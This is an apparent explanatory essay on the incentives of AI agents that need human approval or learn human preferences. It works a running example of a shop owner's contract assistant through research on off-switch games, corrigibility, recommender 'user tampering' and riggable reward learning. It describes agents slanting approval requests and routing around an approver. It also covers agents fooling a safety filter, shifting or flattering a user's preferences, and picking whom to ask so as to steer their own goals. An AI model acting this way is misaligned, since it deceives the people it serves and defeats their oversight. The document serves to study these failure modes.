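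Finally, the assistant may avoid the gate altogether. Getting round Dana earns 10 for certain, so it beats a plain request if doing so lowers the assistant's payoff by less than 6, and a slanted request if it lowers it by less than 4. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two strategies for an agent whose actions a supervisor may block or change. The agent can steer towards situations with less oversight, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch, or it can adapt its behaviour so that the supervisor doesn't intervene. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to stop its dangerous actions. Dana's assistant might use the first strategy by letting the payroll contract expire, so that it can present the switch as an emergency, or the second by recording the switch as a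 renewal, which she has already allowed. Where several people can approve an action, the agent may also be able to choose whom to ask.

### The off-switch game

On these figures, any agent that needs approval seems to have a reason to influence the approver. The main counter-argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the researchers who devised the paperclip game. The paper analyses a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to her, and she knows $U$ but the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's reward is whatever she receives.

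The robot's incentive to wait is the value of leaving the decision to her minus the value of the better of its other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she lets it act when the action is worth $U$. If she allows exactly the actions that benefit her, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help or might harm. Her refusal costs the robot nothing, because she refuses only when the action would have lowered its reward too.

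Suppose the developer now rewards the assistant by the payroll switch's actual value to Dana. That value is $+10$ if her staff stay on fixed hours and $-8$ if she hires weekend workers, whom the new supplier's program handles badly. Dana knows her plans, but the assistant thinks the two cases are equally likely. If it asks honestly, she approves the switch only if her staff will stay on fixed hours, so the request has an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. If it slants the request so that she approves in either case, the expected value is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 8 = 1$. Slanting the request therefore lowers the assistant's expected reward by 4, not counting any further loss from the slanting itself.

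The table compares this with the reward for execution, which pays 10 whenever the switch goes through.

| Assistant's reward | Honest request | Engineered yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each switch that goes through | 5 | 10 |
| The switch's real benefit to Dana | 5 | 1 |

Dana has the same power to refuse in both rows, and only the agent's reward differs. An agent rewarded for execution loses when she refuses and may gain by asking again. An agent that shares Dana's benefit learns from her refusal that the switch would hurt her, so it has no reason to send the same proposal the next morning.

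The result depends on three conditions: the approver judges well, the agent is uncertain, and the agent cannot alter the benefit. Each of these can fail in Dana's shop.

### An approver who judges well

People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out what asking is worth when they do. The agent counts the gain from each good action the person approves and subtracts the loss from each bad action she approves by mistake. If Dana judges correctly with probability $q$, whether the switch is good or bad, an honest request is worth

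$$0.5 \times q \times 10 - 0.5 \times (1-q) \times 8 = 9q - 4.$$

The expected reward from asking honestly equals 1, the value of the engineered yes, when $q = 5/9$. The assistant does better by asking honestly if she is right more than about 56% of the time. It also gains by informing her. If a clearer request raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%, the assistant's expected reward rises from 2.3 to 4.1.

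Below that threshold, an assistant acting in Dana's interests would do better to override her judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove more broadly that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. This advantage depends on a good model of her, and they find that the robot performs worse when it is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is. An assistant that underrates Dana's judgement might conclude that it is helping her by slanting what it tells her.

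Even a perfectly rational approver may know too little to make the best decision. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, while running new code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without asking,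 even though it and the person want exactly the same outcome.

If the assistant could have told her which code it had, she would have run it only when it matched, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Partial communication is less reliable, and can even mean that the assistant asks less often under the best policy. A request to Dana is partial communication, since a few lines can't include everything the assistant has read in the contract.

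An approver who approves nearly everything removes most of the incentive to slant ordinary requests, but she also gives a well-meaning agent little reason to ask. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one $-840$, so she expects 49 and would approve if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. The robot shares every loss and has no interest in misleading her. If she treated the question as a warning, she would stop the grab, and asking would be worthwhile.

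### An agent that is uncertain

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn from the person's answer, and the more certain it already is, the less it can learn. If the assistant were 90% sure that the payroll switch suits Dana, an engineered yes would be worth 8.2, and an honest request would be worth 9 if Dana always judged correctly. The advantage of asking honestly shrinks from 4 to 0.8, and disappears if she is right less than about 92% of the time. If the attention that asking takes were worth more than 0.8 to her, she would be better off not being asked, even if she always judged correctly. An assistant that is completely certain that the switch is good gains nothing from asking, and loses if there is any chance that she will refuse by mistake.

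The assistant's confidence may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so the designer has to give the agent about the right amount of doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects to relying on that. A shutdown button is a last resort for a system that may be faulty, so it should still work when the system has a serious error in its prior beliefs or reward. The objection also applies to Dana's power to refuse, because an error that makes the assistant too sure of what suits her also weakens its reason to ask her honestly.

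The agent may also become certain by legitimate means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats deference as depending on both where the agent gets its information and how well calibrated it is. If the assistant can read Dana's job advertisements, it may know about the weekend workers before it asks. As an agent that asks permission gets better at inferring preferences, it has less to learn from an honest answer.

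The game also ends after one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends it to 100 rounds with two actions, worth $-1$ and $+1$ to the person. If the robot proposes the bad one and she tells it to shut down, it does better to stay on, do nothing that round, and propose the other action in the next. The post suggests giving her a third answer, "wait", which refuses the proposal without ending the robot's work. Dana can already do this, since declining the payroll switch leaves the assistant running.

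### A benefit the agent cannot alter

Like the paperclip game, the off-switch game takes the person's preferences as fixed. Suppose instead that the assistant could make Dana like the new supplier so much that she valued even the bad switch at $+10$. Every switch would then be worth 10 by her new preferences, twice as much as an honest request was worth by her original ones. Rewarding the assistant for real benefit to Dana doesn't remove this incentive, because the assistant would be changing what counts as a benefit to her.

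A developer also has to measure the benefit. If the measure is a satisfaction rating that Dana gives after three months, the assistant has a reason to influence the rating, even though it no longer gains by manipulating her into approving a switch she will regret.

### The gate and the reward

The agent has an incentive to influence the approver because it is rewarded for execution, and the approval requirement alone doesn't create that incentive. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) reach a compatible result for repeated decisions, where at each step an agent acts or asks and a person either trusts it or oversees it. They prove that when the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the person can't lose by it, provided that the two rewards rise and fall together in a precise sense and that asking is a burden to the agent. They present these conditions as specifications that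 a designer has to build into the rewards. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the overseer learned to step in there, although the overseer could only pick a random move that avoided it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, summed over time and maximised, can make an agent satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards. Another option is a reward that doesn't depend on approval.

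Removing the gate while keeping the reward for execution would end the slanting, but only because the assistant would carry out every switch without asking. In the payroll example with equal odds, Dana would then gain 1 per proposal on average. With the gate and a slant that always works, she also gains 1. If the slant gets her to approve only half of the bad switches, she gains 3, and if it never works, she gains 5. Even when the agent has every reason to mislead her, being able to refuse leaves Dana no worse off, apart from the time she spends reading requests.

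## Working out what an agent gains by changing preferences

The inferring version of Dana's assistant may score better if her tastes shift towards contracts that are easy to find. To work out the gain, an analyst needs to know how much score the agent gives up to change her tastes, how much better Dana reacts afterwards, and how many months count towards the score.

### One month of bundles

Suppose the assistant can either arrange custom contracts for Dana, with a separate supplier for each need, or move her to an all-in-one bundle. Each month, the developer computes one satisfaction score from her ratings and from which changes she keeps or undoes. Custom contracts score 5 a month. A bundle scores 1, because Dana misses her old suppliers' telephone support and undoes part of the change. But if the assistant pushes bundles for a month and praises the single bill in its summary, her taste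 shifts, and bundles score 8 in every later month.

Over $H$ months, custom contracts earn the assistant $5H$. Pushing bundles earns 1 in the first month and 8 in each of the other $H-1$ months. The gain from shifting her taste is therefore

$$1 + 8(H-1) - 5H = 3H - 7.$$

If only one month counts, the assistant loses 4 by pushing bundles, and over two months it loses 1. Over three months or more, the shift produces a net gain. Over a year, the assistant earns 89 instead of 60, a gain of 29.

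A year of bundles is worth 12 by Dana's original taste, and a year of custom contracts is worth 60. The shift that gains the assistant 29 therefore leaves her 48 worse off by the standards she had when she installed it. The score omits this loss because it includes only her reactions as they occur.

The same rule works for other shifts. Let $a$ be the monthly score without the shift, $b$ the score while the agent is bringing it about, $c$ the score afterwards, and $k$ the number of months it takes. The gain is

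$$(H-k)(c-a) \;-\; k(a-b).$$

The first term is the improvement over the remaining months, and the second is what the agent gives up to change the preference. If Dana's taste took three months to shift, the assistant would give up 12 points and would not come out ahead until the eighth month. Its gain over a year would fall from 29 points to 15.

The assistant can gain from trying to shift the client's taste even if the attempt might fail. If pushing bundles works with probability $q$, and the assistant goes back to custom contracts when it fails, the expected gain over a year is $33q - 4$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds about 12%. The assistant can also gain if the new taste is temporary. If it wore off after three months, the assistant could push bundles again every fourth month. It would then earn 25 per four-month cycle instead of 20, a gain of 15 over the year.

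If the developer uses discounting instead of a fixed last month, so that each month counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, the gain is $3\gamma/(1-\gamma) - 4$. This is positive when $\gamma$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so only a very short-sighted assistant would leave Dana's taste alone.

The assistant could also raise its score by doing its job better. Suppose a thorough search lowered its score by 1 point in the first month and found custom contracts that scored 6 in each later month. The assistant would gain 10 points over the year, and Dana would be better off by her original taste, but the bundles would still score 19 points higher.

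### Hidden preferences and later clicks

News recommenders have been the main case for studying this incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines systems that learn to collect clicks over a long series of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when such a system manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations because this increases later engagement.

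The system records which posts it has shown and which ones the user clicked. In a simple diagram, the current record and the chosen post determine the next record, and the reward depends on the difference between the two records. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he cares about politics and the other because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next record therefore also depends on the user's interests, which the diagram leaves out and the system can't see.

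Kasirzadeh and Evans add these hidden interests to the diagram at every step. The path from posts through the user's opinion to clicks then continues into later steps:

$$\text{post} \to \text{later interests} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{later reward}.$$

Paths that run only through the record of clicks are regarded as safe, because designers want the system to collect clicks by showing people posts they like. The path through the user's interests gives the system an instrumental control incentive on those interests, which its designers did not mean it to change.

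The system can act on this incentive without a model of the user's mind. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, such recommenders generally don't try to estimate interests directly and learn only from recorded behaviour. Dana's assistant does estimate her preferences, but it could also learn that high scores follow a month of bundles without representing the change in her taste.

### Learnable and exploited

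Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as *learnable* when the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. The change must raise the system's expected reward, so a path in the diagram is not enough. The shift in Dana's taste meets this condition if the score covers at least three months, but not if it covers one or two.

A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy recommends something different from what a policy trained the same way would recommend if its training had taken place in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Testing Dana's assistant for this takes paired training runs, like those for invented deadlines. The simulated customers' tastes respond to what they get in the first run and never change in the second. If only the assistant from the first run pushes bundles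 on people who dislike them, it has learned to use the change in taste.

A difference in behavior between the two worlds doesn't distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence, and neither does an incentive. For example, a recommender that avoids misleading headlines because they put readers off would also behave differently in the two worlds. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a tester would need several runs in each world.

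### Changing the person or changing the score

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject the view that user tampering is a form of reward function tampering. That view may seem natural because the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns any reward.

Tampering with the reward function means changing the rule that turns outcomes into reward. In the standard account, the intended rule doesn't depend on the agent's actions, but the agent works with an estimate of the rule and can influence that estimate. For example, if Dana's assistant could lower the weight its scoring formula gives to telephone support, bundles would score better even though nothing about Dana had changed.

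In user tampering, the reward formula stays the same, so a click or a contract that Dana keeps counts as much as before. The agent instead changes how the person responds to its next action. In reinforcement learning, the person's responses are part of the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering. Most proposed remedies for reward tampering rely on assumptions that fail here.

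The classification depends on what "reward" means. If it means the number the agent receives, Dana's taste is part of the agent's environment, like a supplier's prices. If it means how much Dana values the outcome, a change in her taste changes the reward function itself.

### A simulated news recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether training would produce such a strategy. Their simulated system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user has a separate hidden probability of clicking on a post from each source.

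| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, it multiplies the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They cap the click probabilities at 75% so that users don't click on everything from their own side.

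Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation and gradually corrects it. The system's only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. Each run of 30 began with one of the five users, chosen at random. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each user.

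With left-wing users, the policy showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts during roughly the first quarter of the run, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it hadn't learned to push everyone in one direction. It also used the same strategy on users it wasn't trained on.

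The centrist was the exception. The simulation gives the system no way to polarise centrists, and the policy recommended what this user already liked. This is a partial control, because the strategy did not appear where the system had no way to change the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation calls for a full comparison, with a second training run in which no user's preferences could change, but they don't report one.

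They compared the policy's reward with that of two simpler policies. One recommended posts at random throughout. The other chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate so far. They plot the reward for each user without giving totals, and report that the second simple policy earned about as much as the trained one. Training still settled on the polarising strategy each time they repeated it, with small variations.

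The similar rewards are hard to interpret because the simpler policy also polarises people. About three of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes, and each one makes the user more likely to click on later posts from their own side. The comparison therefore can't show how much more reward tampering brings than a policy that leaves preferences alone. It does show that a system can end up manipulating its users even when a crude alternative gets nearly as much reward.

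The size of the gain depends on the polarisation factor, for which the paper gives no value. Suppose the system already knows that a user is strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post multiplied the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, seven of them would raise it from 40% to the cap of 75%. Those seven posts would earn 0.7 clicks on average and the 23 left-wing posts after them 17.25, for a total of about 18. With a factor of 1.02, even one right-wing post would lose more clicks than it gained, so the best policy would leave the user's preferences unchanged.

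Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. Posts from the opposing side always push a user's views in the same direction, and the effect never fades. Nothing else changes users' views, including posts from their own side and events outside the system. Users also can't leave, however many posts they dislike. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because the basic version provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee applies when the recorded situation determines the probabilities of what happens next, but here they also depend on hidden preferences. The simulation shows that ordinary training can find a tampering strategy if one earns more reward, but not whether real readers respond strongly enough for that to happen.

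A designer could also reward the change in opinion directly. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on an earlier version of this work by training agents with rewards designed to encourage them to shift simulated users' political beliefs. Finding the incentive in such a system doesn't require a causal diagram, because the designer has written it into the reward. The equivalent in Dana's case would be a developer who takes commission from a bundle supplier and rewards the assistant for every customer who comes to prefer bundles.

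### A reward that changes with the person

An ordinary decision problem has one reward function, which scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ the person could be in. The state of mind includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside situation and $\theta$. The same step can therefore have several scores. For example, a month of bundles is worth 1 by Dana's original taste and 8 by her later one.

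Their main example is a user called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. In that state he scores the content at $-100$, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at $+100$. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, using at each step the state he is in at the time. The first showing costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so after $H$ steps the total is

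$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

This is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues conclude that whenever more than two steps count, the best policy is to keep showing Bob conspiracy theories, even though he initially never wanted to see them.

They call this sum the real-time reward, and argue that recommenders trained on clicks in effect maximise it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The score in Dana's case is also this sum. Under this objective, the best policy is the same whether her taste counts as part of the environment or part of the reward function. The analyst can add the current $\theta$ to the description of the situation and use a single fixed rule for the reward, as in an ordinary decision problem.

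Bob's case has a counterpart with a more appealing story. A tired woman is lying on the sofa, and a fitness program can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at $-100$ and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at $+100$. Nudging her at every step scores $100H - 200$ in total, while leaving her alone scores $10H$, so nudging scores higher when $H$ is at least 3. Many people would approve of this influence and condemn the influence on Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the two problems are mathematically identical. No general formula that uses only these numbers can recommend one and reject the other.

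Arguing that the system has made Bob better off because his later scores are so high assumes that scores from different states of mind are on a common scale and that adding them up over time measures how well a life is going. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The same problem affects any defense of Dana's assistant based on its 89 points against 60. Letting Bob's natural self object more strongly, for instance by scoring the first showing at $-10{,}000$, would not help, because his later self could raise his own scores to outweigh the objection, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that deal with such conflicts in different ways, and find faults in all of them.

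### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's tastes also change without an agent's influence. To isolate that influence, Carroll and colleagues compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had always done nothing. They use the term "natural reward evolution" for how the person's state of mind would have developed in that case. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the states of mind she passes through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

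Suppose Dana would have come to like bundles anyway after seeing one in a friend's shop. If the assistant's push only makes this happen a month sooner, it influences her taste for that month but not afterwards. But if the assistant earns more from custom contracts, it might hide every bundle from her so that her taste never changes. By this definition it has influenced her, although an observer would see no change in her.

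Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence also includes side effects, whereas an instrumental control incentive exists only if the agent gains through its effect on the person. They imagine an objective that rewards an agent purely for acting at random. Random actions might still change people, so there would be an incentive for influence, although the agent gains nothing from the change. Similarly, Dana's assistant might move her to bundles only because they are quick to arrange, and her taste could shift as a result. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they don't assume that accidental influence is harmless.

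It is hard to decide what counts as doing nothing. If Dana's assistant did nothing at all, her till software might expire, and a month without a till could change her opinion of many things. Renewing every contract on its old terms might be a fairer baseline, but the choice of baseline could change whether the assistant counts as having influenced her. In an example about misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

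### Long horizons

Dana's shift pays from the third month and Bob's from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Theorem 1, for problems in which the person has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and the change goes only one way. The agent must also be able to reach a point where it can cause the change. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the long-run average score per step that some policy earns once the person has changed, as she then scores it. Let $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ be the best long-run average among policies that never change her. If

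$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{without}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive number $\epsilon$, then over a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

The proof relies on the agent having to change the person only once. This takes a fixed number of steps, and whatever the agent loses in them does not affect its long-run average. After that, its lead over any policy that leaves the person alone grows in proportion to the horizon, so it eventually exceeds the initial loss. In Dana's case the averages are 8 and 5, and their difference is the 3 in $3H - 7$. The initial loss affects only how long it takes for the shift to give a higher total. If the assistant lost 100 points in the first month of bundles instead of 4, the shift would still give a higher total from the 35th month.

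The theorem doesn't give the horizon length it requires, and its conditions are narrow. Bob's example falls outside them because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that wear off. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing always gives 1. Influence gives the higher total reward only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

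Some influence raises the score only over a short horizon. Suppose a summary that oversells a new supplier raises Dana's score from 5 to 7 in the first month, after which she feels misled and scores every later month at 4. The total gain over $H$ months is $3 - H$, so the assistant would oversell if the score covered one or two months, but doing so would lower its total if the score covered more than three. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of misleading headlines, which attract clicks at first but then lose readers' trust. They report that avoiding such headlines was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

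The horizon that matters may be longer than the developer thinks. Suppose the developer trains Dana's assistant one month at a time, but scores each month by a prediction of whether she will still subscribe a year later. That prediction depends on everything the assistant does in between. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps retraining such a system on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that is best for the long-term measure. An analyst using the gain rule should therefore set $H$ to the longest period the measure covers, here a year.

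### Wanting something and rating it highly

So far, the rise from 1 to 8 in Dana's score for bundles has represented a change in what she wants. But the assistant observes only ratings and reversals, which can change for other reasons. Dana might mistakenly believe that the bundle is cheaper, or rate it highly because of flattery in the summary. She might have stopped undoing changes because the undo button is hard to find.

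Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of learning from people mix these causes together. A system using them may infer that people want misleading headlines because they click on them, or that a poor chess player is trying to lose. The paper therefore uses the term "cognitive state" instead of "preferences". Carroll and colleagues leave open which changes should count as changes in the reward. They doubt that new beliefs should count, or changes that come only from having had enough of something, such as not wanting breakfast just after eating it. But they expect that any practical method will fail to separate some of these causes from preferences. The same ambiguity affects language models trained on users' ratings.

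The causes differ in how long they last, which affects their value to the agent. A new taste may persist without further effort. A false belief about the price may last only until the next invoice, and flattery may need repeating every month. Suppose a flattering summary adds 2 to Dana's rating of her custom contracts in the month she reads it, but subtracts 0.5 because it leaves out information she uses. The assistant gains 1.5 in every month that counts, starting with the first.

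| Months that count | Gain from shifting her taste | Gain from flattering her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 29 | 18 |

The assistant gains more by influencing her reactions if the score covers fewer than five months, and more by changing her taste if it covers five or more. Scoring only one month would remove the incentive to shift her taste towards bundles, but the assistant would still gain by flattering her.

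Flattery of this kind also falls outside user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the hidden variable would include a false belief about the price, but not a reaction that changes while all of these stay the same. In their example, one student clicked on articles because his friends were in the photographs. A system that put his friends' faces on every article would get more clicks without making him more interested in politics. In the diagram, this effect goes directly from the post to the clicks, along a path that they regard as safe.

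Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person's scores rise although her preference stays the same. In her original state, she gives a score of 5 when the system does nothing and 0 when it acts on her. In the state its action puts her in, she scores the same two options at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but a system that maximises real-time reward acts on her at every step except the last, because both scores are higher in the second state. Its total reward over ten steps is 185, compared with 50 if it leaves her alone.

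To check whether Dana's preference has changed, the developer can let a few weeks pass without the assistant's summaries, then ask her to choose between a bundle and custom contracts, with the prices and drawbacks stated correctly. If she still chooses custom contracts, the higher ratings for bundles came from a false belief or a passing reaction, and her preference has not changed. If she chooses the bundle, her preference probably has changed, though her choice alone can't show whether the assistant changed it by informing her or by wearing her down.

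## Checking whether the agent can steer the answer by choosing whom to ask

Dana's answer to a question from the assistant can do more than allow one action. If the assistant asks whether she wants bundles or custom contracts and then works towards whatever she says, her answer sets its goal. Asking is then a way of learning preferences, so the two designs overlap. An agent that learns this way may be able to steer its goal without changing anyone's mind, by asking the person who will give the convenient answer.

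### A child asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it. In its running example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor, and its only decision is which parent to ask. That parent gives a definite answer, which the child adopts as its goal. Banking rewards are easier to get, so the banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1.

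Suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to say banker or doctor. The child would get the same answer from either parent, so it expects 5.5 whichever one it asks. This learning process is uninfluenceable because the learned goal depends only on facts the agent cannot change.

If the parents answer independently, each equally likely to say either career, the child still expects 5.5 from asking either one. But in one world in four, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, so the child's goal depends on which parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable but influenceable, and show that no fact about that world could have settled the goal beforehand. A child who hears the mother say banker becomes certain of the banker goal, so every world in which she would say banker must be a banker world. By the same reasoning, the father's answer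 would make this world a doctor world.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child gains 9 by asking the mother. The learning process is riggable, meaning the agent's actions change, on average, which goal it learns. The child already knew both answers, so it gets no new information by asking.

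### The test

The average is over goals, which is possible because a goal here is a rule that gives each course of events a number. An even mixture of the banker and doctor goals, for example, pays 5.5. Let $h_m$ be everything that has happened so far, $h_n$ a complete course of events, and $e(h_n)$ the average goal the agent has learned by the end of it. A process is unriggable if

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\; e(h_n)$$

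is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far. If any two policies give different results, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable only if some rule assigns a goal, or probabilities of goals, to each possible world, and what the agent learns follows from that rule and from its evidence about which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but the case of the independent parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

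The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, compares the test to conservation of expected evidence, a principle of probability. Before you look at a tossed coin, you can't expect looking to move your belief towards heads. Suppose a coin toss determines an agent's goal. Looking makes the agent certain of one goal or the other with equal probability, so on average its belief is the same even split as if it hadn't looked. If the agent can also set the coin to heads, it can change that average, which makes the process riggable.

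### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse for it whichever goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whatever she says. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Asking the father would have avoided the penalty under both the banker goal and the doctor goal.

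Under an unriggable process, the best policy provably never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For every riggable process, payoffs can be reassigned to the goals so that the best policy does accept one. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because the payoffs happen to be favourable.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent loses 0.1 points each turn and asks a parent by walking to their square. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. An agent that treated the mother's predictable answer as settled went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

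When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Its goal stayed an equal mix of banker and doctor until it asked, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 on that mixed goal. The trip scored −0.1 on the doctor goal, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Agreement between the parents therefore doesn't prevent the problem if the agent can predict their answer and is free not to ask.

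### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

In a chess example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap the goals, so that whichever color it plays, its goal is for the other to win. The chance that it ends up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent's best policy is to swap, because it then earns its reward when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

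The test misses this because it checks only how often the agent learns each goal. The swap changes which goal goes with which situation, but not how often the agent learns each one.

If the agent considers enough possible worlds, every unriggable process has the same average goals as some uninfluenceable one, so an analyst can always describe the process as learning about a fixed fact. But that fact may be a strange description of what the agent should want. In the example of the independent parents, if both would say banker, Armstrong and colleagues' matching rule sets the child's goal to one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal.

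An agent can also consult the wrong person simply because that person is closer, even when the process is unriggable. On the grid, the father stands nearer than the mother, and with independent parents the agent learned to ask him, expecting an average reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer should count instead, the agent's true average reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walked the extra distance to ask her.

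### Dana or her deputy

Suppose Dana and her deputy can each answer the assistant's questions. The assistant asks whether to aim for bundles or custom contracts, and the answer sets its goal for the year. It would score 8 points a month with the bundle goal and 5 with the custom goal. Dana would choose custom contracts, and the deputy, who wants a single bill, would choose bundles. The assistant would score 96 points over the year by asking the deputy and 60 by asking Dana, so it gains 36 points by choosing whom to ask, without misleading either of them. If it had to wait for Dana's holiday to reach the deputy, it would accept any delay that lost it fewer than 36 points, even though the delay would lower its score under either goal.

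The average goal must be the same whomever the assistant asks, both when it is installed and at every later point. A newly installed assistant meets this condition because it doesn't know who prefers what. Once it has read six months of both people's messages, it can predict their answers, and the process fails the condition.

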